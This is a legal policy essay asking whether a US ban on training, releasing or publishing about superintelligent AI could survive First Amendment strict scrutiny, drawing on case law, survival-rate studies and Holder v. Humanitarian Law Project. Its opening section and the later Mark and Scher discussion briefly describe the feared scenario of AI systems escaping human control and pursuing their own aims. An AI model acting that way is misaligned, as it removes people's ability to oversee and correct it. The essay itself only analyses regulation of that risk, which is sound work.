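# Could a Ban on Advanced AI Survive Strict Scrutiny if Its Aim Is to Prevent Human Extinction?

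## What strict scrutiny requires, and why an AI ban might face it

Strict scrutiny is the most demanding test that US courts apply to laws restricting constitutional rights. The government must prove that the law serves a compelling interest and that no less restrictive measure would serve that interest equally well. An interest is compelling if it is important and real enough to justify the restriction. In free speech cases, courts apply the test mainly to laws that single out speech for its subject or message.

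Some researchers and lawmakers want to stop the development of superintelligence, AI that exceeds human ability across most cognitive tasks. They fear that people will lose control of AI systems that pursue their own aims, which in the worst case would kill everyone. Other experts think extinction is unlikely. A developer who challenged a ban in court would argue that building a model, or publishing the knowledge needed to build one, is a form of speech. If the judges agreed and applied strict scrutiny, the government would have to defend the ban with evidence about a catastrophe that has never happened.

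### The levels of review

The First Amendment to the US Constitution forbids laws "abridging the freedom of speech", but courts have never read this as banning every law that makes speech harder. Courts classify laws by how directly those laws burden speech, and the classification often determines the outcome of the case.

Suppose a town council wants to reduce crashes at a dangerous road junction. It could lower the speed limit, ban every sign wider than three feet within 200 feet of the junction, or ban election posters within that distance. A court would review each of these rules differently, even though they have the same aim.

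A speed limit does not restrict speech, so it gets rational basis review. Governments nearly always win under this test, because judges ask only whether lawmakers could reasonably have thought the rule would help, and the challenger has to rule out every reasonable basis for it.

The ban on wide signs restricts speech, but it applies equally to the candidate, the bakery and the church, and an inspector can enforce it by measuring the signs. Lawyers call such a rule content-neutral, and courts apply intermediate scrutiny to it. The town must show that the rule serves an important interest and does not burden substantially more speech than necessary, but it need not choose the least restrictive rule available. Courts use much the same test for laws aimed at conduct that happens to carry a message. The leading case is *United States v. O'Brien* (1968), in which the Supreme Court upheld the conviction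 of a man who had burned his draft card in protest. The government had reasons for wanting draft cards intact that were unrelated to anyone's opinion of the war.

The poster ban is a content-based law because it restricts signs based on their subject, so it triggers strict scrutiny. In *Reed v. Town of Gilbert* (2015), a dispute over a town's sign rules, the Supreme Court held that a law that distinguishes speech by subject is presumptively unconstitutional, even if the officials who adopted it did not object to any message. The line between content-based and content-neutral laws is not always clear, however. In *City of Austin v. Reagan National Advertising* (2022), the Court treated a billboard rule as content-neutral even though an inspector had to read each billboard to apply it, because the rule depended on whether the sign advertised something located elsewhere.

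The government carries the burden of proof under both strict and intermediate scrutiny. But the challenger must first show that the restricted activity is speech, or close enough to speech for the First Amendment to apply. Election posters clearly qualify, but whether AI does is a large part of the dispute.

### The steps of strict scrutiny

If the candidate sues over the posters, the court presumes the ban is invalid, and the town has to justify it at every step.

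Strict scrutiny first requires a compelling interest. Preventing road deaths should qualify, while keeping roadsides tidy probably would not. The town also has to show that it has an actual problem, so a judge will want crash records from this junction and will give little weight to the general point that crashes are bad.

Next the town must show that the ban advances the interest. It needs evidence that posters cause crashes, such as reports of drivers who missed the light while looking at a poster, or a drop in crashes at similar junctions after posters came down. If drivers crash because a hedge hides oncoming traffic, removing the posters won't prevent those crashes.

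The law must also fit its aim, a requirement lawyers call narrow tailoring. A law is underinclusive if it leaves alone much that threatens the same aim. If the town bans election posters but lets a car wash keep its flashing billboard on the same corner, the ban does little for safety, and a judge will start to suspect that safety was never the reason. Gilbert lost for roughly this reason. It had tightly limited signs directing people to events such as church services while allowing larger signs of other kinds. The Court assumed for the sake of argument that traffic safety was a compelling aim, but still struck the rules down. A law is overinclusive if it restricts more than its aim requires, and the same law can have both faults. The poster ban is also overinclusive if it covers a small notice in an upstairs window that no driver could read.

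Last, the court looks for a less restrictive means. The town might have limited the size of posters, moved them back from the kerb or trimmed the hedge. An alternative counts only if it would work about as well, but once the candidate proposes a plausible one, the town must prove that it would fail. The Supreme Court placed this burden on the government in *United States v. Playboy Entertainment Group* (2000).

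Many judicial opinions do not separate the last three of these steps. A law that fails any step is struck down, which is one reason few speech restrictions survive.

### Two different bans

A ban meant to prevent extinction could target training or publishing. A ban on training forbids an activity, running the computations that turn a huge body of text and other data into a model. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, is mainly a ban on training. A ban on publishing forbids people to release something they already have, such as model weights (the numbers, set by training, that determine what a model does) or a research paper describing a training method.

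A challenger could most easily argue for strict scrutiny if the law banned research papers. People write papers for other people to read, and a law against papers on how to build superintelligence would single them out by subject, just as the town singled out election posters. If the law stopped papers before they were published, it would also be a prior restraint, which courts distrust even more. The argument is harder for model weights, because people don't read them the way they read papers. It is harder still for training, which is an industrial process in a data center, and a cap on computing power would apply regardless of what the training data was about.

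### The dispute over which test applies

*Regulations Targeting Large Language Models Warrant Strict Scrutiny Under the First Amendment* (Paradis, 2024) makes the fullest argument for applying strict scrutiny to both weights and training. Paradis, a lawyer who also teaches at Columbia, separates an AI system into inputs, outputs, algorithms and the model itself (the weights). Algorithms are instructions, and courts have long applied the milder *O'Brien* test to limits on spreading instructions, including those for tax evasion and making illegal drugs. Paradis argues that the weights of a large language model are instead data that encode an enormous body of human expression. People choose that body of text, and their choices affect the model's output. A model trained only on Fox News transcripts would give starkly different results from one trained on MSNBC. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024),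 a case about social media moderation, the Supreme Court described curating other people's speech as expressive activity, and Paradis sees no principled reason to treat curating training data differently. Paradis also argues that weights can be protected even though they are unreadable in raw form, since the same is true of the pits on a compact disc. Paradis concludes that laws targeting the size, development or dissemination of language models should face strict scrutiny, but concedes that this is contestable and limits the argument to language models, leaving aside systems built to play Go or fold proteins.

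Even if all of that is right, strict scrutiny may not apply, because a content-neutral law gets intermediate scrutiny even when it restricts pure speech. In *Turner Broadcasting v. FCC* (1994), the Supreme Court agreed that cable companies engage in speech when they choose their channels. It still applied intermediate scrutiny to a law that made them carry local stations, because the law did not depend on what the stations broadcast. A cap on training computation looks similarly content-neutral. Paradis's argument is stronger against a law that defines forbidden models by the information they contain or the explanations they can produce. The argument also gives the government a possible basis for restricting research papers, since a sufficiently detailed paper on training begins to resemble a set of instructions.

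Peter Salib, Doni Bloomfield and Alan Rozenshtein reject the premise about weights in Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem*, to which Paradis was partly replying. They were defending SB 1047, a California bill that the governor later vetoed. It would have required developers of the largest models to rule out certain hazardous capabilities, such as helping to make biological weapons, or take precautions against their use. They argue that no human writes a model's weights and no human can read them; leading experts needed months to begin unpacking one medium-sized model. Because the weights express nothing to anyone, they reason, a restriction on them targets what they do. They compare it to a ban on outdoor fires in a dry year, which is lawful even though protesters cannot burn effigies until it rains. In their view, a safety law should face intermediate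 scrutiny at most. But they allow that a law might fail even that test if a state deliberately set safety standards too high for anyone to meet. An outright ban on training is close to such a law, although they also think a state may require a developer to shelve a model until safety methods improve.

In *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech*, a 2024 law review article, Salib, who advises the Center for AI Safety, argues that no one has a speaker's right to what an AI model produces. An AI system has no constitutional rights. Its creators built it to be able to say practically anything, including much that they have never thought of or would reject, so its words are no more theirs than a child's words are the parents'. The user isn't the speaker either, having only asked the question. A company's speech rights derive from those of the people in it, so it cannot have a right that none of them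 has. Some protection remains, because people have an interest in hearing AI outputs and in using AI as a tool for their own speech, but laws that burden listening or tools face more lenient tests. Salib warns that if courts did treat outputs as protected speech, some narrow safety rules might survive, but legislators would have to limit them so much that they would provide far less safety.

Barthold (2026), in *AI + 1A*, a paper for the think tank TechFreedom, reaches the opposite result by starting from the reader's rights. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law that required Americans to send in a postcard before the post office would deliver communist propaganda from abroad. Barthold reads this and similar cases as establishing a right to receive information whatever its source, which would cover a machine's words. Barthold's second argument, which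 is close to Paradis's, is that a company makes editorial choices when it selects training data, sets a model's objectives and builds its guardrails. Barthold answers the objection that no human chose the particular words by pointing to Jackson Pollock, who did not know where every drop of paint would land but whose canvases the First Amendment surely protects. Barthold admits that the helpful passage in *Moody* was not strictly necessary to the Court's ruling, and accepts that a state may regulate an AI company's data practices, cybersecurity or energy use.

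That last concession matters for a training ban. Barthold mainly targets laws about what chatbots may say, such as bans on AI companions for minors, whereas a ban on training doesn't dictate a model's answers. It does deprive the public of whatever the banned model would have told them, but a zoning rule that stops a newspaper from building a printing plant has a similar effect on a small scale, and nobody thinks zoning needs strict scrutiny for that reason. A challenger would do better to cite *Minneapolis Star v. Minnesota Commissioner of Revenue* (1983), where the Supreme Court struck down a special tax on the paper and ink that publications used. Because the state had singled out the materials of the press, the Court demanded a much stronger justification than it would for an ordinary tax. A law that restricts computing power only when someone uses it to train AI could face the same objection,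 if training a model is at all like printing a newspaper.

### What courts have said so far

Courts have mostly not addressed whether AI output is speech. *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025) was a suit by the mother of a teenager who killed himself after conversations with a chatbot. A federal judge in Florida let the case proceed and doubted that the chatbot's output was speech, reasoning that no human had made an expressive choice behind it. Barthold criticizes that reasoning at length. The parties later settled.

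The case closest to a training ban is the one that Elon Musk's company xAI brought in April 2026 against a Colorado law requiring developers of "high-risk" AI systems to take reasonable care against algorithmic discrimination. The US Justice Department joined the suit on xAI's side. According to JURIST's *Colorado sued by xAI over supposed constitutional violations in new AI bill*, the company contends that developing an AI model is itself expressive. If a court accepted that, challengers to a training ban could show that it restricts expression, which is the first step in a free speech claim. The rest of xAI's speech claim would help them less. In the complaint, quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Elon Musk’s xAI Sues Colorado Over AI Anti-Discrimination Law* (2026), xAI accuses the state of making developers "embed the state's preferred views" in their systems, which a training ban would not do.

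The court has not decided. It halted enforcement in April, and the legislature then replaced the law with a narrower one, SB 26-189, due to take effect on January 1, 2027. EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* points out that the new law drops many of the provisions xAI had challenged, which may make some or all of its claims moot. The suit was still pending, however. The legal news site LawFuel reported that the halt also covers the new law and lasts until 14 days after the court rules on xAI's request for a preliminary injunction, which would suspend the law while the case proceeds. xAI must file that request within 28 days of the state completing its rules. The rules were still in draft on October 26, 2026, when Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, asked for changes on behalf of the US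 Chamber of Commerce.

xAI did get a ruling in Minnesota, though an uninformative one. It had sued over a state ban on AI tools that produce fake nude images of real people, which Minnesota defends as narrowly tailored. On September 4, 2026 a federal judge refused to suspend the ban. As AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison* records, the judge relied mainly on the company's three-month delay in suing and on the absence of irreparable harm, and did not discuss whether xAI was likely to win on the First Amendment. xAI has appealed.

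In August, a federal court in San Jose came closer to the underlying issue in a case about social media feeds. Techdirt's *Federal Court Rules That Blocking Speech Is Protected By The First Amendment* (2026), which is hostile to the ruling, reports that the court held that the First Amendment covers a platform's decision to block posts but not its decision to recommend them. If other courts follow, the editorial argument that Paradis and Barthold both draw from *Moody* will apply to fewer cases. Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* reports that OpenAI has also raised the First Amendment against a widow who alleges that ChatGPT helped a gunman plan the Florida State University shooting that killed her husband.

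Under current law, strict scrutiny is likely for a ban on publishing research papers, uncertain for a ban on releasing model weights, and less likely for a ban on training defined only by computing power. From here on, this report assumes, for the sake of argument, that it applies to all three. A ban that survived strict scrutiny would also survive the milder tests, while one that failed might still stand if courts applied intermediate scrutiny instead.

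## How rarely speech laws survive the test

Some laws survive strict scrutiny, even though the law professor Gerald Gunther famously called it "'strict' in theory and fatal in fact" in 1972. An AI ban would therefore not automatically fail if a court applied the test. How many laws survive depends heavily on which courts and rulings one counts.

### Winkler's census

Winkler (2006), in *Fatal in Theory and Strict in Fact*, checked Gunther's line against the published federal decisions that applied strict scrutiny from 1990 through 2003. Database searches for the test's usual phrases found more than 4,000 cases. Winkler kept those with a final ruling that applied the test, and counted each provision separately when a court reviewed several in one case. Judges upheld the law in 137 of 459 applications, or 30%. Winkler had suggested that Gunther would be right for practical purposes if the figure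 were below 10%.

Judges upheld 22% of speech laws (49 of 222), the lowest rate of any category. The rate was 24% for laws burdening fundamental rights such as voting, 27% for laws that classified people by race or a similar trait, and 33% for laws burdening freedom of association. It was much higher for laws burdening religious liberty, at 59%, but most of those cases arose under statutes in which Congress had told courts to use strict scrutiny, often when prisoners or others sought exemptions from general rules. When the religious liberty claim rested on the Constitution itself, the rate was 21%.

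Among the speech cases, survival varied widely with the kind of law:

| Type of speech law | Applications | Upheld |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on access to court proceedings and records | 26 | 50% |
| Rules on soliciting for charity | 12 | 50% |
| Indecency laws | 15 | 33% |
| Campaign speech laws | 82 | 24% |
| Viewpoint discrimination in access to public forums | 28 | 4% |
| Sign ordinances | 18 | 0% |
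| Other | 41 | 10% |

A ban on AI training or research would belong under "other", where Winkler put laws on fortune-telling, masks and the rental of violent video games. Four of the 41 laws in that category survived. The largest of the more successful categories covers measures that close a courtroom or seal its records, usually against the press, and hardly concerns speech. Without it, the survival rate for speech laws drops to 18%.

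One finding favors a ban passed by Congress. In speech cases, judges upheld 59% of federal restrictions, 21% of state ones and 4% of local ones. Part of the gap reflects the kinds of laws each level of government passes. Local authorities, for example, adopted all 18 of the sign ordinances. But federal laws also did better than state laws of the same type. Winkler used logistic regression to estimate how each factor changed the odds of survival with the others held constant. Across all rights, the odds were nearly four times as high for an act of Congress as for a state statute. Federal agency rules had no clear advantage, which could matter if an agency restricted AI research without a new law. Laws did worse in later years, and better in appeals courts than in trial courts, perhaps because parties appeal the harder cases. In speech cases, the party of the president who appointed the judge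 made no significant difference.

The 59% figure is weak grounds for optimism, however. It is based on 37 applications, 20 of which concerned access to courts. The law survived in ten of the other 17, but many of those 17 involved campaign or indecency laws, which would give a court little guidance on a ban on developing a technology.

### Reading the survival rate

Any such rate depends on which laws reach a final, published ruling. Legislators drop some bills on their lawyers' advice, and few people challenge a law that seems sure to stand. George Priest and Benjamin Klein argued in 1984 that parties tend to settle clear cases, so plaintiffs should win about half of those that remain, however strict the legal rule. Challengers in the census won 70% of their cases, and Winkler does not explain the discrepancy. He also notes that judges may be more likely to publish an opinion when they strike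 a law down, which would make laws appear to fail the test more often than they do.

The main figures exclude rulings on preliminary injunctions, the stage at which xAI lost its first round in Minnesota and where a developer would probably begin a challenge to a training ban. The data also end in 2003. By then the survival rate had fallen from about 40% in the early 1990s to 20%, and *Reed* later confirmed that strict scrutiny applies even to mundane rules such as Gilbert's sign code, so the rate today could easily be different.

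The 22% survival rate is at best a starting point for a new kind of law, because it summarizes rulings about yard signs, campaign money and indecent phone messages. A ban meant to prevent extinction would have a far weightier aim than any of those laws, but the evidence of danger would be much more speculative, and Winkler's data cannot show how judges would weigh the aim against the evidence. The data do show that judges applying strict scrutiny sometimes uphold speech laws, so a government defending an AI ban would not be asking for something unheard of.

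Governments do much better under intermediate scrutiny, though less well than they once did. Valeska (2026), in *Intermediate Scrutiny as Proportionality Review in First Amendment Doctrine*, collected 434 federal appeals decisions from 2006 through 2025 and found that challengers won 40% of them. An earlier study by Ashutosh Bhagwat found a rate of about 27% for 1983 to 2005. In Valeska's sample, challengers won 35% of cases against content-neutral rules, which would probably include a cap on training computation.

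The two datasets don't match exactly. Valeska looked only at appeals, included preliminary injunctions, and counted a case as a win for the challenger if the court granted any relief. The appeals courts in Winkler's sample upheld 39% of laws across all rights, so the gap between the tests may be narrower than the difference between 22% and 60%. The milder test is also a serious one. Valeska attributes much of the change to judges who now ask for evidence and for reasons why a narrower rule would not work, but concedes that the mix of cases may also have changed.

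### The Supreme Court's count of one

The Supreme Court gave a much lower count in *Free Speech Coalition, Inc. v. Paxton* (2025), which upheld a Texas law requiring pornographic websites to check visitors' ages. Justice Clarence Thomas wrote for the majority that in the First Amendment context the Court had "held only once that a law triggered but satisfied strict scrutiny". That case was *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), about a ban on aiding foreign terrorist groups, and Thomas called even that an unusual application of the test.

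Thomas's count is compatible with Winkler's 22% because the two cover different courts. Between 1990 and 2003, the Supreme Court applied strict scrutiny 12 times across all rights, while lower federal courts did so 447 times. Thomas's count omits lower-court rulings, such as the D.C. Circuit's 2024 decision upholding the TikTok law. It also includes only cases in which a majority of the justices agreed both that strict scrutiny applied and that the law passed, which excludes two well-known cases in which the restrictions survived.

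In *Burson v. Freeman* (1992), the Court upheld a Tennessee law against campaigning within 100 feet of a polling place. Four justices applied strict scrutiny and found that the law passed. Justice Antonin Scalia supplied the fifth vote but reasoned that the area around a polling place was not a traditional public forum, so strict scrutiny did not apply.

*Williams-Yulee v. Florida Bar* (2015) concerned a Florida rule that barred candidates for judge from personally asking for campaign money. The state bar had disciplined Lanell Williams-Yulee for a fundraising letter. Five justices agreed that the rule survived strict scrutiny, but as Thomas points out in a footnote to *Paxton*, only four of them thought that the test applied. The fifth, Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg, thought states should have more latitude to regulate judicial elections. The footnote doesn't discuss *Burson*, but in that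 case too, only four justices both applied strict scrutiny and found that the law survived it.

The count also omits *Austin v. Michigan Chamber of Commerce* (1990), in which a majority applied strict scrutiny and upheld limits on corporate campaign spending. The likely reason is that the Court overruled *Austin* in *Citizens United v. FEC* (2010). "Only once" is therefore best read as a count of holdings that still stand.

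The excluded cases remain useful to a government defending a ban, especially *Williams-Yulee*, because five justices joined the part of the opinion that applied strict scrutiny. Williams-Yulee argued that the rule did too little, since a candidate's campaign committee could still ask for money and the candidate could then thank the donors. Chief Justice John Roberts answered that a state may begin with the most pressing part of a problem. Williams-Yulee also argued that the rule did too much, since a mass mailing puts little pressure on anyone. Roberts replied that the First Amendment requires narrow tailoring, not perfect tailoring, and that a rule separating harmless requests from harmful ones would be unworkable. The Court also accepted that public confidence in judges is a compelling interest even though it is hard to document.

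Congress could cite that reasoning if a developer objected that a limit on computing power would cover some harmless models and miss some dangerous ones. But the comparison is imperfect, because Florida's candidates could still discuss any issue and raise money through their committees, while a developer under a training ban would have no comparable way to produce the forbidden model.

In *Burson*, the four justices who applied strict scrutiny said that states may address potential problems at the polls before any damage occurs. That reasoning would help a government defend an AI ban, but the justices confined the relaxed standard of proof to speech that threatens to interfere with voting itself. They also relied on a long history of election fraud and intimidation, and on the fact that all 50 states restricted activity in or around polling places. Superintelligence has no such history, and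 lawmakers have reached no comparable consensus on how to control it.

### Three tests under one name

Judges have reached such different results partly because they disagree about what strict scrutiny is for. In *Strict Judicial Scrutiny* (2007), Fallon finds three versions of the test in the Supreme Court's decisions, all expressed in the same words.

The harshest version is close to an absolute prohibition, with an exception for measures needed to avert a catastrophe or something near it. Fallon's examples include an opinion in which Scalia would have allowed state or local governments to classify people by race only in a social emergency involving "imminent danger to life and limb", such as a prison race riot. In the second version, judges weigh the law's benefits against the burden on the right and give the right some extra weight. In the third, judges look for illicit motives. If a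 law fits its stated aim badly, they infer that officials may really have wanted to suppress a message they disliked.

Fallon concludes that the Court usually applies a nearly fatal test in speech cases, but did little more than balance interests in *Burson* and *Austin*. In *Burson*, the justices who applied the test asked for little evidence of intimidation or fraud and did not press Tennessee to explain why the campaign-free zone had to be 100 feet. Fallon thinks the best explanation for these different versions of strict scrutiny is that individual justices shift between them depending on how much they value the right at stake. Fallon doubts that the versions belong to separate areas of law or form successive steps of one test.

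An AI ban would face different difficulties under each version. Under the first, which sounds the most hostile, extinction would clearly count as a catastrophe, so the argument would be about whether the danger is real and how close it is. A government whose own experts disagreed about both would struggle to show that the danger was "imminent." Under the balancing version, judges could give weight to a small chance of an enormous loss, but they would have to decide how likely the loss must be, and how strong the evidence, to justify a ban. Under the motive test, a cap on computing power that applied regardless of what a model might say should do fairly well. Judges would be more suspicious of a law against papers on a particular subject, especially if its sponsors had attacked the researchers' opinions.

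In *Paxton*, Thomas came closest to the first version, writing that strict scrutiny does its job only if it is "fatal in fact absent truly extraordinary circumstances". Justice Elena Kagan, dissenting with two colleagues, described it as highly rigorous but not fatal, and thought the Texas law might well pass. The majority rejected strict scrutiny partly because it would cast doubt on age checks that had long seemed acceptable, even in physical shops. Kagan accused the majority of deciding the outcome first and then finding a test to produce it. Judges who believe strict scrutiny is almost always fatal have a reason to apply a milder test if they want to uphold an AI ban.

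If courts do apply strict scrutiny, two questions that Fallon found unresolved in 2007 would matter. The first is how broadly to define the government's interest. Preventing human extinction is obviously compelling, but a particular ban might only reduce the risk somewhat, and a court could ask whether that reduction is compelling. The second is how to treat a precaution that restricts a great deal of harmless activity because nothing narrower would work as well. Fallon's example is a security measure that reduces the risk of a calamitous terrorist attack more than any narrower rule could. The measure is necessary to achieve that reduction but badly tailored, and the Court had apparently never said which consideration should prevail.

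When a less restrictive alternative would be less effective, Fallon would have judges ask whether the law's added protection justifies its added restriction. This is less favorable to the government than the usual rule, under which courts disregard less effective alternatives. The answer could decide a case about an AI ban, because developers cannot reliably tell before a large training run whether it will produce a dangerous system. A ban broad enough to stop the dangerous runs would probably stop many harmless ones too.

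## Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project: the speech law that passed

The one speech restriction that Thomas counted as surviving strict scrutiny was part of a federal law against helping terrorist groups. The plaintiffs wanted to teach two such groups to resolve disputes peacefully, and the government had no evidence that such teaching had ever led to an attack. The Supreme Court still upheld the law 6–3 because it accepted a prediction by Congress and the State Department. A government defending an AI ban would also ask judges to accept a prediction, so it would almost certainly cite *Holder*. How much the case would help depends on which facts the government proved in 2010 and which the justices took on trust.

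### The lessons and the law

The Humanitarian Law Project is a human rights organization with consultative status at the United Nations. According to the opinion, available in full in Justia's *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), it sued in 1998 with its president, Ralph Fertig, a retired administrative law judge. A Tamil physician and five nonprofit groups serving people of Tamil descent joined them. The plaintiffs wanted to work with the Kurdistan Workers' Party (PKK), which sought an independent Kurdish state in southeastern Turkey, and the Liberation Tigers of Tamil Eelam (LTTE), which sought a Tamil state in Sri Lanka. The Secretary of State had designated both as foreign terrorist organizations in 1997.

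Fertig and the Project proposed to train PKK members to settle disputes peacefully through international law and to petition bodies such as the United Nations for relief. They also wanted to campaign on behalf of Kurds in Turkey. The Tamil groups had similar plans, including helping the LTTE negotiate peace with the Sri Lankan government, but the LTTE's military defeat made most of those plans moot before the justices ruled.

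The law makes it a crime to knowingly give "material support" to a designated group. When the Court ruled, the maximum sentence was 15 years, or life if someone died as a result. Material support includes money, weapons and explosives, but also training, expert advice and services. Congress defined training as teaching a specific skill rather than general knowledge. A person who gives support is guilty even if they oppose violence, as long as they know the group is designated or has engaged in terrorism.

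The plaintiffs had held back for fear of prosecution and asked for a ruling before they acted. The Court allowed this because the threat of prosecution was credible. The government had already charged about 150 people under the law. An AI developer could probably also challenge a criminal ban without first breaking it.

### Why the milder test did not apply

The government argued that the law regulated conduct and so had to pass only the intermediate test from *O'Brien*, the draft card case. Chief Justice Roberts, writing for the majority, disagreed. Whether the plaintiffs could speak to the PKK depended on what they said, because the law made it a crime to teach the group a specific skill but not to share general knowledge. It did not matter that the law mostly covered things like cash and guns. Roberts compared the case to *Cohen v. California* (1971), in which the state had used an ordinary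 breach-of-the-peace law to convict a man for the words on his jacket.

This part of the ruling would help an AI developer. Suppose Congress banned any assistance to a project to build superintelligence. The ban would regulate conduct if prosecutors used it against a company that supplied chips. But if they used it against a researcher for explaining a training method, the offence would be the communication itself, and the more demanding test would apply under *Holder*.

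Roberts called that test "a more demanding standard", not strict scrutiny, and he did not examine whether a less restrictive law would have worked as well. The plaintiffs had proposed one, a rule covering only speakers who intended to further a group's illegal activities. Roberts rejected it as a misreading of the statute, because Congress had required such intent in neighboring provisions but not in this one.

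Later readers, including Thomas in *Paxton*, have nonetheless treated the decision as an application of strict scrutiny. So does Cole (2013), who represented the plaintiffs and points out that the government had never argued that the law could pass anything stricter than the intermediate test. The government won under a standard it had not claimed to meet, so *Holder* is a poor guide to narrow tailoring. If a developer proposed mandatory safety testing as an alternative to a ban, the opinion would do little to help the government explain why testing would not be enough.

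### How harmless help could lead to violence

Both sides agreed that combating terrorism was an "urgent objective of the highest order", so the Court did not have to decide whether the interest was compelling. The plaintiffs argued that their help would advance only the groups' lawful work. For Roberts, whether a terrorist group keeps its lawful work separate from its violence was an empirical question, and Congress had answered it in 1996 when it found that such groups are "so tainted by their criminal conduct" that any contribution furthers the crimes. Congress had also repealed an exception for humanitarian aid in a related provision, which Roberts took as a sign that it had considered and rejected the plaintiffs' view.

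The government's main evidence was an affidavit by Kenneth McKune of the State Department. McKune stated that the PKK's insurgency had killed more than 22,000 people, and that an LTTE truck bomb had killed 100 people at the central bank in Colombo in January 1996. He also stated that terrorist groups do not separate charitable funds from funds for violence, and that some had spent money raised for charity on arms and explosives. He reported that the UN refugee agency had closed a camp in northern Iraq after the PKK took control of it.

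Roberts reasoned from this that help with peaceful activities frees up resources a group can use for violence, and makes the group look legitimate, which helps it recruit and raise money. He also reasoned that such help could damage relations with allies such as Turkey, a NATO member that was fighting the PKK and would probably object even if the Americans were only teaching law.

Roberts then applied this reasoning to the lessons. The PKK might use its new negotiating skills to buy time, recover from a setback and attack again. If it learned to petition the United Nations for relief, it might receive money that it could spend on weapons. Roberts added that if such training could do only good, Congress could not have stopped Americans from teaching dispute resolution to the Japanese government during the Second World War.

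The evidence for these steps was uneven. The government had ample proof of the killings and some proof that terrorist groups diverted funds, but almost no evidence about legal training. Roberts supported the claim about buying time with a single book, which described how the PKK had suspended its armed struggle and later resumed it.

### Informed judgment in place of proof

Roberts made up for the missing evidence by deferring to the government, which means accepting the judgment of Congress or the executive on a question of fact or prediction. He noted that judges do not start the day with briefings on new threats, and that in this field information is hard to obtain and the effects of an action are hard to assess. The government must therefore often rely on "informed judgment rather than concrete evidence". He thought it would be dangerous to demand specific proof that the plaintiffs' lessons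 would support attacks, because the law was meant to prevent attacks by cutting off help.

Roberts limited the Court's deference to questions of fact and did not extend it to what the First Amendment means. He also gave weight to Congress and the executive having reached the same conclusion. He wrote that the government need not "conclusively link all the pieces in the puzzle" when it seeks to prevent "imminent harms in the context of international affairs and national security". In support, he quoted *Zemel v. Rusk* (1965), a case about travel to Cuba, in which the Court had said that Congress must paint with a broader brush in foreign affairs than at home. A lawyer challenging an AI ban would dispute both that the harm is imminent and that the context is international.

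### What the Court left open

Roberts considered it most important that Congress had not restricted independent advocacy. Fertig could still praise the PKK in print, lobby Congress on behalf of the Kurds and even join the PKK, but he could not teach its members a skill or campaign under its direction or in coordination with it. The law also applied only to a limited number of designated groups, which could contest their designations in court. Congress had also clarified several definitions after lower courts found them vague.

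The Court upheld the law only as it applied to the lessons. It found the plans for political advocacy too vague to judge in advance, so the plaintiffs lost on that point without learning how much coordination would make advocacy a crime. Roberts added two reservations, both quoted in ABA Journal's *Supreme Court Upholds Law Banning Even Peaceful Support for Terrorist Groups*. The Court was not suggesting that a restriction on independent speech would be constitutional, even if the government showed that the speech benefited terrorists. It also was not suggesting that Congress could ban the same kinds of support for domestic organizations.

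### Breyer's dissent

Justice Stephen Breyer felt strongly enough to read his dissent aloud, the ABA Journal reported. He and the two justices who joined him, Ginsburg and Sonia Sotomayor, accepted that the government's interest was compelling but asked how stopping these particular lessons would serve it.

Breyer wrote that a group can redirect a donation to buy guns, but that it is far from obvious how it could redirect a lesson on petitioning the United Nations. McKune's affidavit dealt with funds, financing and goods, and Breyer saw no sign that Congress had considered this kind of teaching. He also thought the majority had misunderstood the word "relief". The plaintiffs' court papers showed that they meant recognition under the Geneva Conventions, not money. The government itself had never mentioned the book about the PKK's return to arms.

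Breyer thought the argument about legitimacy would justify far too much, because speaking up for a group nearly always makes it look more respectable. Independent praise probably does so more than praise the group has helped to arrange, yet the law banned only the coordinated kind. During the Cold War, the Court had protected people who joined the Communist Party for its lawful activities, even though it accepted Congress's findings that the party answered to a movement that used sabotage and terrorism. Roberts replied that Congress had drawn a workable line between coordinated and independent speech.

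Breyer's objection to the standard of proof matters most for AI. He argued that people can misuse almost any knowledge, so if "general and speculative" arguments were enough, the government could forbid the teaching of any subject by invoking national security. He would have read the law to cover this kind of speech only when the speaker knew or intended that it would help a group's terrorism. He would defer to the government on matters such as relations with Turkey, but he thought judges must decide for themselves whether those matters justify criminalizing speech.

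### Carrying the reasoning over to AI

In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) argue for applying *Holder* to AI. Both work for AI safety organizations, Mark at the Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative and Scher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. They cite *Holder* to support a licensing system for the release of AI models, not a ban on training. They note that the Court did not require proof that the PKK or the LTTE was about to attack the United States, and they conclude that speculative future harms can support a compelling interest. They compare a developer who openly releases a dangerous model to a person who gives material support, because the model provides dangerous people with resources they would otherwise lack.

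They think some AI risks fit *Holder* better than others. They write that some courts may find loss of control too abstract, but that the spread of biological weapons with AI's help would be analogous. That seems right, because in the bioweapons scenario, as in *Holder*, someone with violent aims gets useful help from someone who may mean no harm. If people lose control of an AI system, there may be no such recipient, because the danger comes from the system itself. A judge would have no record of the system's past attacks or diversion of charitable funds to examine.

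But Mark and Scher overstate the decision. In a footnote, they say the Court found the ban within the least restrictive means, based on "substantial research" into how terrorist groups use negotiation to stall. Roberts made no finding in those terms, and the only research he cited on stalling was the book about the PKK.

Mark and Scher's claim about speculative harms also needs qualifying. The plaintiffs had conceded that the interest in combating terrorism was compelling, and the killings were a matter of record. The justices relied on prediction only to connect the lessons to the violence. In a case about extinction, the government would have to predict both the danger itself and the banned activity's connection to it. *Holder* does not rule this out, but the Court has never decided whether preventing a danger that is only predicted can be a compelling interest. Mark and Scher seem to recognize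 the difficulty, since they expect the government to have an easier time under intermediate scrutiny.

*Holder* also applies poorly to open release, because a developer who posts model weights online is addressing the public, not a designated group. The law barred Fertig from holding a class for the PKK, but it did not stop him from publishing a manual on petitioning the United Nations, even if PKK members were sure to buy it. Posted weights and research papers are more like the manual. *Holder* would better support a law against giving a model to a terrorist group or working for one as an engineer. Existing law probably forbids both, since it covers intangible property and expert advice.

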